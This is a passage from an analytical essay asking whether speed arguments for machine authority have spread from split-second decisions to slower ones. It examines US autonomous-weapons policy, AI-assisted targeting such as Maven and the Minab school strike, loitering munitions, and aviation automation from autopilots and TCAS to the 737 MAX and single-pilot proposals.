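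Some provisions became stricter in 2023. The 2012 version required a weapon to complete its attack within the time its commander intended, and the 2023 version also limits the area. It states that modifying an existing weapon to make it autonomous requires senior review. This covers the cheap software upgrade described earlier, unless the upgraded weapon is exempt. Officials must also explain in writing why they consider a weapon exempt.

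It is unclear how much the boundary has constrained anyone. In 2019, seven years after the directive introduced senior review, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, or those who did had obtained a waiver, which the deputy secretary of defense can grant for urgent military need. The department later declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has since required notice of waivers, as AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records. But an exempt weapon doesn't need a waiver, so a wide exemption could mean that Congress is never notified.

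The text may soon change again. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, to keep up with AI, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the exemption's future is unclear. A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how he would protect American and allied troops if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement.

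Annual review gives officials a regular chance to notice that a weapon's circumstances have changed, which might have helped with Patriot, but also to widen the exemption a little. In the earlier illustration of small steps, yearly revisions would extend the longest permitted window from two seconds to a minute in 36 years instead of almost four centuries. CSIS wants the update to tighten the rules in one respect, by counting software that selects targets and directs other weapons as an autonomous weapon itself.

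### A fast threat and slow approvals

Even the slowest of these decisions to fire had to be made within minutes, so the record of air defence cannot show whether the argument from speed has given machines authority over decisions that take days. It does include one recent case in which the argument was applied to slow decisions made by people.

In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to treat delays in handling requests for counter-drone equipment as operational risks. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the order covers radio frequencies, safety reviews and permission to connect systems to military networks, and that it aims to cut the wait for network permission from months to weeks or days for tested systems. A spokesperson for the task force in charge told Vincent that it "will not accept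 a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

A safety review does not have to finish in seconds just because a drone can cross a fence in seconds. Bases do remain exposed for as long as the paperwork takes, and drones have been flying over them, which is a legitimate reason to hire more reviewers or drop useless steps. The spokesperson instead argued from the speed of the threat.

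This order gave machines no new authority, because people still grant the approvals. Reviewers keep the formal right to refuse, but a corrected version of the order in November instructed officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Some of the approvals depend on weapon safety reviews, which are a good opportunity to discover before anyone fires that a system's criteria for recognising a threat are too broad.

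## Choosing targets: did the speed argument move from defence to planned attack?

A ship's crew has seconds to respond to an incoming missile. Armed forces planning a strike on a building have more time because the building doesn't move, and they used to spend hours or days reviewing such a strike. If machines now do much of that review and officials justify this by speed, the speed argument has spread to decisions that leave time to deliberate.

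### From finding a target to striking it

American officers distinguish deliberate targets, which staff select in advance, from dynamic ones, which turn up during the fighting. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) and Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describe roughly how a deliberate target gets approved:

1. Intelligence analysts nominate a site. It gets a number in a database run by the Defense Intelligence Agency, and one agency is responsible for keeping the entry up to date.
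2. Military lawyers review the site.
3. A commander approves it. This is usually a three-star officer, or someone more senior if the target is sensitive.
4. In the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, reviewers check that the target is still legitimate. If something looks odd, they can ask for software to compare new satellite images with old ones.
5. After the strike, analysts assess the damage.

Dynamic targets go through a quicker sequence, which the US Air Force calls find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The 1991 Gulf War gave the Air Force a strong reason to shorten it. Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers, then drove away within minutes. Coalition aircraft hunted the launchers for weeks, but the Air Force's Gulf War Air Power Survey (1993) found no solid proof that they had destroyed any. By the early 2000s, Air Force leaders wanted to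 complete the sequence in under ten minutes.

This was a fair argument from a deadline, since a launcher has to be hit before it leaves. It was also partly about defence, because destroying a launcher stops it from firing another missile. So the speed argument could spread to attack independently of its use for ships' guns.

But a strike can be made faster without giving a machine more authority. Suppose a launcher stays in place for 30 minutes and a strike takes 60: 20 to analyse images, 15 to pass information between headquarters, 5 for a commander to decide and 20 for an aircraft to arrive. Software that did the first two jobs instantly would cut the total to 25 minutes, fast enough to reach the launcher before it moves. Removing the commander's decision would save only another 5 minutes.

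### Weapons that wait for a target

A weapon that is already overhead also saves the flight time. Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy, an early loitering munition, in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. An operator launches it towards an area, where it circles and searches for radar signals. If it detects a signal that matches a radar in its library, it dives at the source without further human approval.

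A radar crew can switch off its radar at any moment, so there may be very little time to attack it. The people who launch a Harpy have far longer to decide where to send it, much as a ship's crew can decide in advance when to put its gun in automatic mode. But the gun fires only at things that approach the ship, while a Harpy searches a large area, possibly long after anyone last checked what was there.

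The Harpy's successor, the Harop, has a camera, and its operator can pick the target and call off the attack. In this case better technology gave people more control, whereas a slippery slope would have left them with less.

Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023). They found that a person normally approves each attack, but that it is often unclear how much control that person has. They also worried about the use of these weapons against people and in towns. Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) cites reports that Ukrainian forces use some loitering munitions that attack without approval in the last stage of flight.

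That last step probably has more to do with jamming than with speed. An operator steers the drone by video, and the link tends to fail near the target, where jamming is heaviest. Similarly, a UN panel of experts on Libya reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had software that let them attack without a data link to the operator. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation distinguishes three reasons for military autonomy (data volume, decision speed and broken communications) and considers the last the strongest.

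Broken communications are a separate reason for letting a machine decide, distinct from the deadline, rivalry and volume arguments. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect, so the operator can keep control until impact. The cable removes the need for the machine to decide, even though it makes nobody faster.

The machine's accuracy, m in the delegation rule, probably falls as it moves from radars, which give off a distinctive signal, to targets that don't, such as a person on a street. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but not in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. People are far from perfect at identifying targets too. Ramos, who led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, once authorised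 fire on the wrong position and wounded two of his own soldiers, even though all his sources of information agreed. He thinks software should have pointed out contradictions in the information, but a person should still have decided.

### Target lists in Gaza

Israel's use of software to propose targets in Gaza is the best-known case from before 2026. The Gospel recommended buildings, and Lavender rated people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was male. The officers also said the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

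The army denied this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists, that the system is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify every target.

If the officers are right, no physical limit forced the 20-second reviews. The reported attacks were often on people at home at night, which left hours for review. Reviewing each of 37,000 people for an hour would take 100 officers about 46 eight-hour days. More officers would shorten that, so the problem was the number of people to review.

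Israeli officials had described the benefit in those terms before the war. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its software had produced 100 a day. His comparison is about output and gives no reason to think that any one target would have disappeared while an analyst looked at it.

### Maven

The Pentagon also justified the American counterpart, Project Maven, by the volume of data. It started the project in 2017 because drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. The software picked out objects of interest, and people decided what to do about them.

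The current version, the Maven Smart System, does much more. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how it combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture. It can list targets by type, rank them by importance, and suggest which unit should attack and with what. After a strike it can read the damage reports and produce a new list. The software company Palantir makes the system, and in late 2024 it gained Claude, the language model made by Anthropic. (Anthropic refuses to let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and the government has since barred it from military work.)

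Estimates of the time saved measure different things. Albergotti writes that Maven condenses hours or days of work into minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said that AI tools turn processes that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". Two people who know the system told The Washington Post that it had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. These could all be true, since compiling a list, matching weapons to it and planning a campaign are separate jobs. But none of the estimates shows how long a person spent checking whether a target matched its database entry.

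### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. The White House put the total at more than 13,000 after 38 days.

That first day works out at one target every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have had longer for each. American planners had been preparing targets in Iran for decades and added hundreds more in the weeks before the attack, so many people working at once could have done most of the review beforehand. Checking each of 1,000 targets for an hour in the two days before the war would have taken 63 reviewers, each working two eight-hour shifts.

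The Pentagon had instead been cutting some of the people who did such checks. In 2022 it introduced a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, but it ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). The team at Central Command, Cooper's headquarters, went from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). Over two eight-hour shifts, ten specialists could have given each of the 1,000 targets nearly ten minutes, while one could have given each 58 seconds. In practice they would have concentrated on the riskier sites, but one person can't check many of those either.

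This makes the volume argument look rather weak in this case, because it is hard to argue that machines must do the work for lack of people while also reducing their number.

It is also unclear what the speed achieved. In Klare's account, officials said in effect that quick strikes stopped Iran from rebuilding what it had lost, which may have been true early on. But by July Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, and Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory.

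### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from 156 to 182. The Pentagon investigated but had not published its findings by late November.

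The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show that a wall separated it from the base by about 2016, but American records still listed it as military. Just Security reports that the preliminary inquiry traced the error to this outdated entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen because the military's systems did not exchange data.

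At first, the evidence suggested that AI had not caused the error. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts too, and thought AI would probably not have made this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. They said the base was a deliberate target that would have been on a list for years, whereas the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets.

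Later reporting described a larger role for Maven. Bloomberg, citing people involved in the internal review, reported that the site was among Maven's recommendations for the first day and that some staff trusted those recommendations too much. It also reported that no civilian-harm specialist had assessed the site. EconoTimes, summarising the investigation, notes that Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision, but this is his own assessment, not the inquiry's.

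These accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. People created the error and failed to correct it. Maven then appears to have recommended the site on the basis of that error, and people approved the recommendation. It remains uncertain how much Maven changed the outcome, because the site might well have been on the target list anyway.

One detail suggests how it could have mattered. Some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to a summary of Bloomberg's findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article whose title goes well beyond the evidence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. If both statements are accurate, the staff relied on a check that the software was not performing.

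Lack of time alone does not explain the error, because a slow process had already failed to catch the wrong entry over about ten years, most of them peaceful. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform carried alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored them, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders ignored the alerts for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

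This is the most important evidence in the case, though it comes from anonymous sources. The machine had prompted people to slow down, and they chose not to. The United States had set the deadline by scheduling the start of the war. Surprise may have been a good reason to keep to that date, but commanders could have left an unverified site off the first day's list, since a building would still be there the next day.

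There was no rush after the strike. Analysts normally follow a notable strike with a full review of all the relevant intelligence, but by early July, four months later, commanders had not ordered one. An official told Cohen that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a person or a machine decides.

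Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This might help a lot, because people neglect work like comparing thousands of old entries with new satellite images. It also means that machines are used to check targets as well as propose them, and the reason given is accuracy rather than speed.

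### Which argument moved?

Officials use "speed" for several different things here.

| Reason given | Used for | Kind of argument | What would remove the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| The launcher will drive away | Faster strikes on mobile missiles | Deadline | Nothing, once the launcher is about to leave |
| The enemy jams the link | Loitering munitions that finish an attack alone | None of the three | A link that resists jamming |
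| People find too few targets | Israeli target software | Volume | More analysts |
| There is too much video to watch | Maven in 2017 | Volume | More analysts |
| Leaders must decide "faster than the enemy can react" | AI tools in Iran, including Maven | Rivalry | A slower opponent |
| The Pentagon must adopt AI at "wartime speed" | The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy | Rivalry | Competitors who also slow down |

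Only the launcher needs a quick decision for physical reasons. Cooper justifies using AI in Iran partly by volume, because the tools "sift through vast amounts of data", and partly by rivalry. Rivalry matters in war, since an Iranian missile crew that survives the first hour can fire in the second, but it matters far more for some targets than for others. Nothing Iran could have done on 28 February made it urgent to strike a building whose database entry was a decade old.

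The deadline argument from air defence therefore does not seem to have spread to planned attack. None of these officials cited a ship's gun as a precedent. The word "speed" did spread, and it suggests a deadline even when the reason for speed is an opponent or a shortage of analysts. *Decisions without deciders*, a commentary in the Space Review, openly treats volume as a problem of speed. It argues that no process with a human in the loop could keep pace with the number of choices in a crisis, such as whose communications get priority. It proposes setting the rules beforehand and keeping records of the factors the software used.

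Officials still cite speed for planned attacks, although the time windows are much longer than in air defence. Formally, this is not creep. Cooper insists that humans will always make the final decision, so formal authority has not moved, and Maven was extended deliberately. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary put one office in charge of it and made AI-enabled decision-making central to the military's command network. In practice, though, authority may have shifted. Nobody seems to have formally decided that staff should trust Maven's lists more or check them less, but some staff did, if Bloomberg's sources are right. The US directive on autonomous weapons would not necessarily cover this, because Maven proposes targets and does not fire.

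Members of Congress have begun to ask about AI targeting. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) announced a hearing on 16 September on software that proposes targets and the loss of human control. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told the hearing that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The five listed witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon or Palantir. The commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, has no power to pass legislation.

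### A minimum time to decide

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* calls on Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Defences against incoming rockets and shells would be exempt because physics limits how long they have to respond, and commanders could waive the rule when necessary.

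The five-second figure comes mostly from studies of drivers who take back control from an automated car. With less than about three seconds, drivers cannot form even a minimal understanding of the situation, and they gain little after about seven. Five seconds falls between that three-second minimum and the delay of about ten seconds in position updates that, in research on combat identification, left people significantly worse at identifying targets.

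One objection is that China or Russia might field weapons without any such delay and win the exchange. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that this would be a disadvantage but replies that American systems already tolerate delays. Data often arrives late because of weak connections or limited computing power, and even Aegis and Patriot leave their supervisors a few seconds. This reply is only partly convincing. A force can function with a delay of a few seconds, but engineers are trying to remove most of those delays, and an opponent may succeed first.

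For planned strikes, the objection to the five-second rule hardly matters, because five seconds adds almost nothing to a review that lasts a day. But the rule would also do little good. The 20 seconds reported from Gaza is already four times what it requires, and nobody can discover in five seconds that a naval building has become a school. On the illustrative curve used earlier, a person has only a 60 per cent chance of finishing even an urgent decision in that time.

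A longer minimum would make more sense for fixed targets, and the proposal allows for longer windows where many civilians are present. An hour for each building would delay any single strike by at most an hour, and it need not reduce the number of strikes in a day, because different people can review different targets at the same time. A military with enough reviewers could still hit 1,000 targets in 24 hours, so the longer minimum would mainly require more staff. A mobile launcher would need a shorter minimum, since an hour's wait would usually mean losing it.

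The reviewers at Minab apparently had a day or two, but time alone would not have been enough. They also needed a current image, the missing analyst's note or someone whose job was to look for civilians. A rule could require one source of information other than the machine's recommendation before anyone approves a fixed target. Auditors could check this more easily than whether an officer spent an hour thinking.

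The waiver is harder to get right. Commanders need to be able to act when a delay would get people killed, but according to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed the warnings about old intelligence. If the same people can waive the minimum whenever they are in a hurry, they will waive it on the days when they approve the most targets.

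## Aircraft: what reasons were given each time automation took over more of the flight?

An airline pilot may have an hour to decide whether to fly around a storm, but only half a minute to avoid another aircraft. If machine authority justified by speed spreads, automating the half-minute decisions should have made it easier to automate the slower ones. Aviation is a good test because it has been automating for more than a century, and its regulators and accident investigators publish their reasoning.

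| Change | In service from | Main reason given | Was it a deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 1930s | Fatigue | No |
| Automatic landing | 1965 | Fog | Partly |
| Two crew instead of three | Mostly 1980s | Cost and reduced workload | No |
| Limits on the pilot's commands | 1988 | Preventing stalls and structural damage | Partly |
| Collision-avoidance instructions | About 1990 | Too little time to ask a controller | Yes |
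| Automatic ground-collision avoidance | 2014 | Pilots who black out or lose track of the ground | Yes |
| Automatic nose-down trim on the 737 MAX | 2017 | Handling rules and the expense of retraining | No |
| Emergency landing without a pilot | 2020 | Incapacitated pilots | No |

### Fatigue, fog and cost

Lawrence Sperry, an American inventor, demonstrated a gyroscopic stabiliser near Paris in 1914 by taking his hands off the controls while his mechanic walked out on a wing. Later versions were most useful for giving pilots a rest. In 1933 Wiley Post flew round the world alone in under eight days with a Sperry autopilot. People can hold a heading, but not for 20 hours at a stretch. The reason for automation here was fatigue rather than a need to act faster than a pilot could, and a second pilot would also have solved the problem.

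British engineers developed automatic landing because fog kept closing London's airports. In June 1965 a British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown on a passenger flight. An airliner on a normal approach descends about 12 feet per second, so a pilot who first sees the runway from 200 feet has about 16 seconds before touchdown. A pilot who first sees it from 50 feet has about four, which is hardly enough to notice that the aircraft is off the centreline and correct it. But the crew could always climb away and land somewhere else, so automatic landing was needed only if the flight had to reach its scheduled airport.

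Speed was even less of a reason for removing the flight engineer. A long-haul airliner of the early 1950s might carry two pilots, a navigator, a radio operator and an engineer, who managed the engines, fuel, hydraulics and electrical supply. American rules required an engineer on airliners above 80,000 pounds until the mid-1960s, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a workload assessment. Airlines and unions then argued for years about whether a third crew member was needed. In 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the next generation of jets. The Boeing 767 entered service with two pilots the following year.

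Airlines could remove the flight engineer because manufacturers had automated much of the job's routine work and new screens showed faults to the pilots. This saved a salary, and nobody had to claim that engineers were too slow. It is the best case in aviation for the view that cost and staffing drive automation. But the two pilots took over the engineer's decisions, so the machine gained less authority than the loss of a crew member might suggest.

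### Limits on what a pilot can command

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner whose computers could block a pilot's command throughout a normal flight. They prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, stalling the aircraft or pulling more than 2.5 times the force of gravity. Airbus argued that a pilot who suddenly saw a hillside could pull the stick all the way back and get the best safe climb at once, without having to judge how close the aircraft was to stalling.

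That is a deadline argument, and it is reasonable for the hillside, but the limits also apply when the pilot has plenty of time. Electronic controls also had other advantages, including lower weight and similar handling across Airbus models. Boeing's 777 warns and resists a pilot who approaches the same kinds of limit, but the pilot can exceed them by pulling hard enough. Both manufacturers faced the same physics, so it can't explain why Boeing gave the pilot the final say and Airbus gave it to the computer.

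A limit that the pilot cannot override depends on accurate sensor data. In 2008 a Qantas A330 was cruising off Western Australia when one of its data units sent false readings of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight computers reacted as if the plane were stalling and pitched the nose down twice, injuring more than 100 people.

### Thirty-five seconds to miss another aircraft

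In 1986 an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. Congress then required American airliners to carry the traffic collision avoidance system, TCAS, which works independently of air traffic control:

1. About once a second, it sends a radio query to nearby aircraft. Their transponders reply with their altitude, and the delay in the reply gives their distance.
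2. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate how long remains before the closest approach.
3. If that time falls below a first threshold and the altitudes are too similar, it announces "Traffic". The crew look for the other aircraft but do not yet manoeuvre.
4. Below a second threshold, it tells the crew to climb or descend, whichever will separate the aircraft more.
5. It transmits its choice to the other aircraft, whose TCAS must then choose the opposite. If both choose the same direction at once, the one whose transponder has the higher identification number reverses.
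6. When the danger has passed, it announces "Clear of conflict", and the crew return to the controller's last clearance.

The thresholds depend on altitude. Below about 1,000 feet above the ground, TCAS gives no instructions to climb or descend.

| Altitude | "Traffic" warning | Instruction to climb or descend |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 feet | 25 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 2,350–5,000 feet | 30 seconds | 20 seconds |
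| 5,000–10,000 feet | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 10,000–20,000 feet | 45 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Above 20,000 feet | 48 seconds | 35 seconds |

The designers assumed that pilots would respond within five seconds and then climb or descend at 25 feet per second. With 35 seconds' warning, the aircraft would move about 700 feet. If the crew spent the first 15 seconds checking with the controller, it would move only about 460 feet, and at low altitude the check would take up all the warning time. Hiring more controllers would not help much, because their radar picture may be several seconds old and speaking an instruction takes several more.

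The crew cannot check the calculation, so the machine has the real authority, even though a pilot flies the manoeuvre and a human is formally in the loop. That authority lasts less than a minute and covers only climbing and descending.

### Überlingen: two good plans at once

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a DHL cargo Boeing were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Tupolev carried 69 people, many of them schoolchildren, and the Boeing had a crew of two. One controller in Zurich was working at two screens while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and part of the system that warned of conflicts.

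The controller noticed the problem late. According to the German investigators' 2004 report, 43 seconds before the collision he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the command to climb, but the captain followed the controller, who then repeated his order. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

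The two machines had coordinated correctly, and both aircraft would have been safe if both crews had obeyed them. The controller's plan would also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. The disaster happened because one crew obeyed its machine and the other obeyed the controller, and the written guidance on which to follow was incomplete and partly contradictory. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in the same way in January 2001.

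In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, ruled that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if the controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such an instruction, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the conflict is over.

The new rule gave the machine more authority over a human professional, but this was not creep, because the time to decide was as short as before and a public body wrote the rule down. The rule has not spread to controllers' slower work either, and they still decide routes and altitudes when aircraft are minutes apart.

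Since 2009 Airbus has offered an autopilot that flies the TCAS manoeuvre itself in those seconds, partly because pilots sometimes respond late or too sharply. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) records a March 2025 change in European law to permit a newer collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xa. Its designers used a computer model of encounters to work out the best instruction for each situation in advance.

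### Waiting until the pilot should have acted

Flying a working aircraft into the ground caused about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Some pilots were concentrating on a target, and others had blacked out in a hard turn. A warning can help a distracted pilot only if he or she notices it, and it cannot help a pilot who is unconscious.

The Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre, then returns control to the pilot.

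The last safe moment is a matter of geometry. If an aircraft dives at an angle γ and a speed v, then pulls up at n times the force of gravity without changing speed, it loses a height of

(v²/g) × ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 450 metres of height in a 5g pull-up. In the dive it falls 177 metres every second, so a system that acts 1.5 seconds early must begin the pull-up about 265 metres higher.

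Acting early adds a safety margin but also interrupts pilots who fly low on purpose, so the engineers tested how close to the ground pilots were willing to go. A pilot who was aware of the danger would normally have pulled up by the time 1.5 seconds remained, which meant that a system that waited until then would rarely interfere with an attentive pilot. The engineers' priorities, in order, were to do no harm, not to impede the pilot, and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came third because pilots would switch off a system that got in the way of their flying.

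Pilots can also override the manoeuvre. In *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (2016), Lyons and colleagues found that reports of saves helped to build F-16 pilots' trust in Auto GCAS. In one 2016 case, a student over Arizona blacked out in a turn at about 17,000 feet. His instructor shouted at him to recover while the aircraft dived faster than sound. Auto GCAS began pulling up at around 8,700 feet, and the student came round in time to help. By early 2019 the Air Force credited the system with saving eight pilots, and later counts are above ten.

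Here the pilot gets the first chance to act, and the machine acts at the deadline. This works unusually well because the computer can calculate the deadline, as in Inagaki's take-off analysis, and because conscious pilots almost never intend to fly into a hill.

### When the machine gave the pilots a deadline

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX so that the aircraft would meet the rules on handling, not because pilots were too slow. The engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s without simulator training. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved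 necessary.

MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. If the pilot corrected this with the electric trim switches, MCAS paused for five seconds and could then start again. The crew could stop it for good by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail, but first they had to recognise what was wrong amid several other alarms. Boeing had not mentioned MCAS in the pilots' manual.

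In October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia counteracted MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic nose-down trim system, more than 20 times before their aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. The Ethiopian crew had read the guidance issued after the first crash and cut power to the electric trim motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel.

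Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds. The House committee found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Rather than making up for slow human reactions, the automation had created a situation in which pilots had to react quickly to correct it.

Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX until late 2020. The revised software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once for each high reading, and pilots can always counter it by pulling on the control column. They must also train in a simulator. The software still has the same function but much less authority, so automation can be reversed, though in this case that happened only after 346 people had died.

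### Landing without a pilot

In 2020 the FAA approved Garmin's Autoland for a small Piper aircraft. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can press a button to start the system, or it can start by itself. It chooses an airport based on weather, fuel and runway length, announces its plan by radio, lands and stops the engine. These choices can take many minutes, and a healthy pilot would have time to make them. The system makes them because nobody else on board may be able to fly, not because a person would be too slow.

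Autoland was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when it engaged after a twin-engine King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The two pilots on board were conscious, and their company said they chose to leave it on because of icing, mountains and uncertainty about the fault. That may well have been wise, but it meant that within six years of its introduction, a system designed for pilots who were unable to fly had landed a plane whose pilots were able to fly it themselves.

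Airliners have no equivalent. Airbus tested one possible component in its DragonFly project, in which the aircraft responded to a simulated incapacitated crew member, according to AviTrader. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expects DragonFly may remain at the research stage for some years because regulators do not support flying with fewer pilots.

### Two pilots

European rules require two pilots on every commercial turbojet and on any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. According to Travel Tomorrow, Airbus and Dassault asked EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, between 2019 and 2022 to let one pilot fly a large aircraft alone during the cruise while the other rested. Both pilots would be present for take-off and landing. AviTrader described the Airbus A350 as suitable and the Boeing 787 and 777X as possibly suitable.

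Airbus said that pilots could "better organise their presence in the cockpit during the cruise phase". A lawyer for ALPA, the largest pilots' union, said Airbus was presenting the proposal as a remedy for tired crews in some parts of the world, and replied that those places should have better rest rules (Francis, 2025, *RCO Update*). Sleep was also the reason for Wiley Post's autopilot. But long flights now carry extra pilots so that crews can rest in turns, and the proposal was meant to reduce the number of extra pilots. The ITF, an international federation of transport unions, calls this cost-cutting in its press release *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

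Manufacturers also told EASA's researchers that cockpits were already automated enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise. This resembles Volokh's point that a first step makes a second easier. Some of the equipment is also the same, as the study of the proposal assumed that the autopilot would fly TCAS manoeuvres by itself. People had accepted that equipment because a collision was seconds away, and it became part of a plan to leave a pilot alone for more than two hours.

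That study was the work of Dutch and German aerospace centres. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments to ask whether the arrangement could be as safe as two pilots. They concluded that in some situations nobody could currently demonstrate this, for several reasons:

- A pilot takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague is incapacitated, according to an earlier simulation. Cameras and heart monitors are less accurate, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired.
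- A person who has just woken can think poorly for up to 35 minutes. An airliner at 900 kilometres per hour covers 525 kilometres in that time.
- A pilot flying alone has nobody to check decisions. In one experiment a pilot dealing with a sick passenger picked an unsuitable airport, and the mistake came to light only when the other pilot returned.
- Healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours, and the solo periods would last from 120 to 150 minutes.

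Together, the first two findings mean that if the pilot at the controls collapsed, the aircraft would have to manage the flight without a pilot until the other pilot had woken, become fully alert and taken over, which could take more than half an hour. A full crew would have plenty of time to deliberate over many of the decisions in that period, such as where to divert.

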